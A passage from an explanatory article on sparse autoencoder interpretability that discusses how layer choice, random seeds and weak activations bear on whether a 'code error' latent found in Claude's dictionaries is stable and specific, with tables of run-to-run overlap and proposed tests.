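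There is less evidence on the effect of the layer. Chanin and colleagues saw no clear pattern in absorption across the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method doesn't work in later layers, because by then the model has copied the first letter from the word itself to the token where it will write the answer. Information about an error might move the same way, which is another reason to record activations at the end of the line as well as at `rihgt`.

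Two training runs give different latents even with the same text, layer and dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had a counterpart in the other run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. The table gives the fraction of latents shared between dictionaries trained on the output of a layer's feedforward network.

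| Model | Latents in each dictionary | Share found in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | about 32,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Some of the latents without a counterpart had clear, high-scoring descriptions, so a convincing error latent could appear in one run and be missing from the next. Overlap was higher for autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on total activation, the type used for Claude. But it fell as dictionaries grew, and Claude's are much larger than any in the table. Anthropic published only one dictionary of each size, so outsiders can't tell whether the code error feature would appear again in a second run.

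Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed. If similar error latents appeared in several of these dictionaries, the shared seed could be part of the reason.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement between runs in a smaller model, GPT-2. Across 96 dictionaries trained on one layer, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. The latents that almost never reappeared fired less often than stable ones and had less effect on the model's predictions. Their directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same part of the activation space.

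One run could have one latent for undefined names and one for null pointers, while a second run has two latents that each respond to a mixture of both. Comparing latents one by one would suggest that the runs learned different features. A fairer comparison would check whether some combination of the second run's error latents reproduces each error direction from the first run.

### Weak activations

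Most tests of error latents focus on strong activations, but a latent can fire weakly on far more text. The LessWrong reader who counted the safety-related latents also pointed out that, by Anthropic's grading, the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent occurs on text unrelated to the bridge. If the code error feature is similar, "code error" describes only a minority of its activations.

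Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weaker activations are less specific. The strength of a direction might represent the model's confidence. The latent might activate strongly on central examples of a concept and weakly on related ones, or its label might be slightly wrong. The autoencoder might fail to separate two features, or directions that aren't quite at right angles might interfere.

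A feature can interfere with the error latent even if the two are unrelated in meaning. If an unrelated feature has strength 20 and a cosine of 0.1 with the latent's encoder row, which has length 1, it adds 2 to the latent's pre-activation. With a bias of −1, a ReLU latent would then fire at 1 on correct code, while a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 3 would not fire.

Each explanation predicts something different for an error latent:

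| Explanation of weak activations | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Activation rises with the probability that the model gives to an error report |
| Related concepts | Weak activations cluster on warnings, error handling or risky code |
| Interference | Weak activations have no common theme and follow strong activity in latents with similar directions |
| Part of another computation | Setting only the weak activations to zero makes predictions worse on correct code |

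One could test for confidence with a name that might come from `from helpers import *`. A reader can't be sure this name is undefined, so the latent should fire less strongly on it than on `rihgt`, where the correct spelling is one line above.

Templeton and colleagues observed that setting weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error, which suggests that many weak activations are dispensable. But a small change to the residual stream can still affect later layers. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that a latent with a clear meaning only at high activations might contribute to other computations at low ones. If so, switching off the error latent completely could harm the model's predictions on correct code, and a tester might mistake that harm for evidence about how the model handles bugs. Switching off the strong and weak activations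 separately would avoid this mistake.
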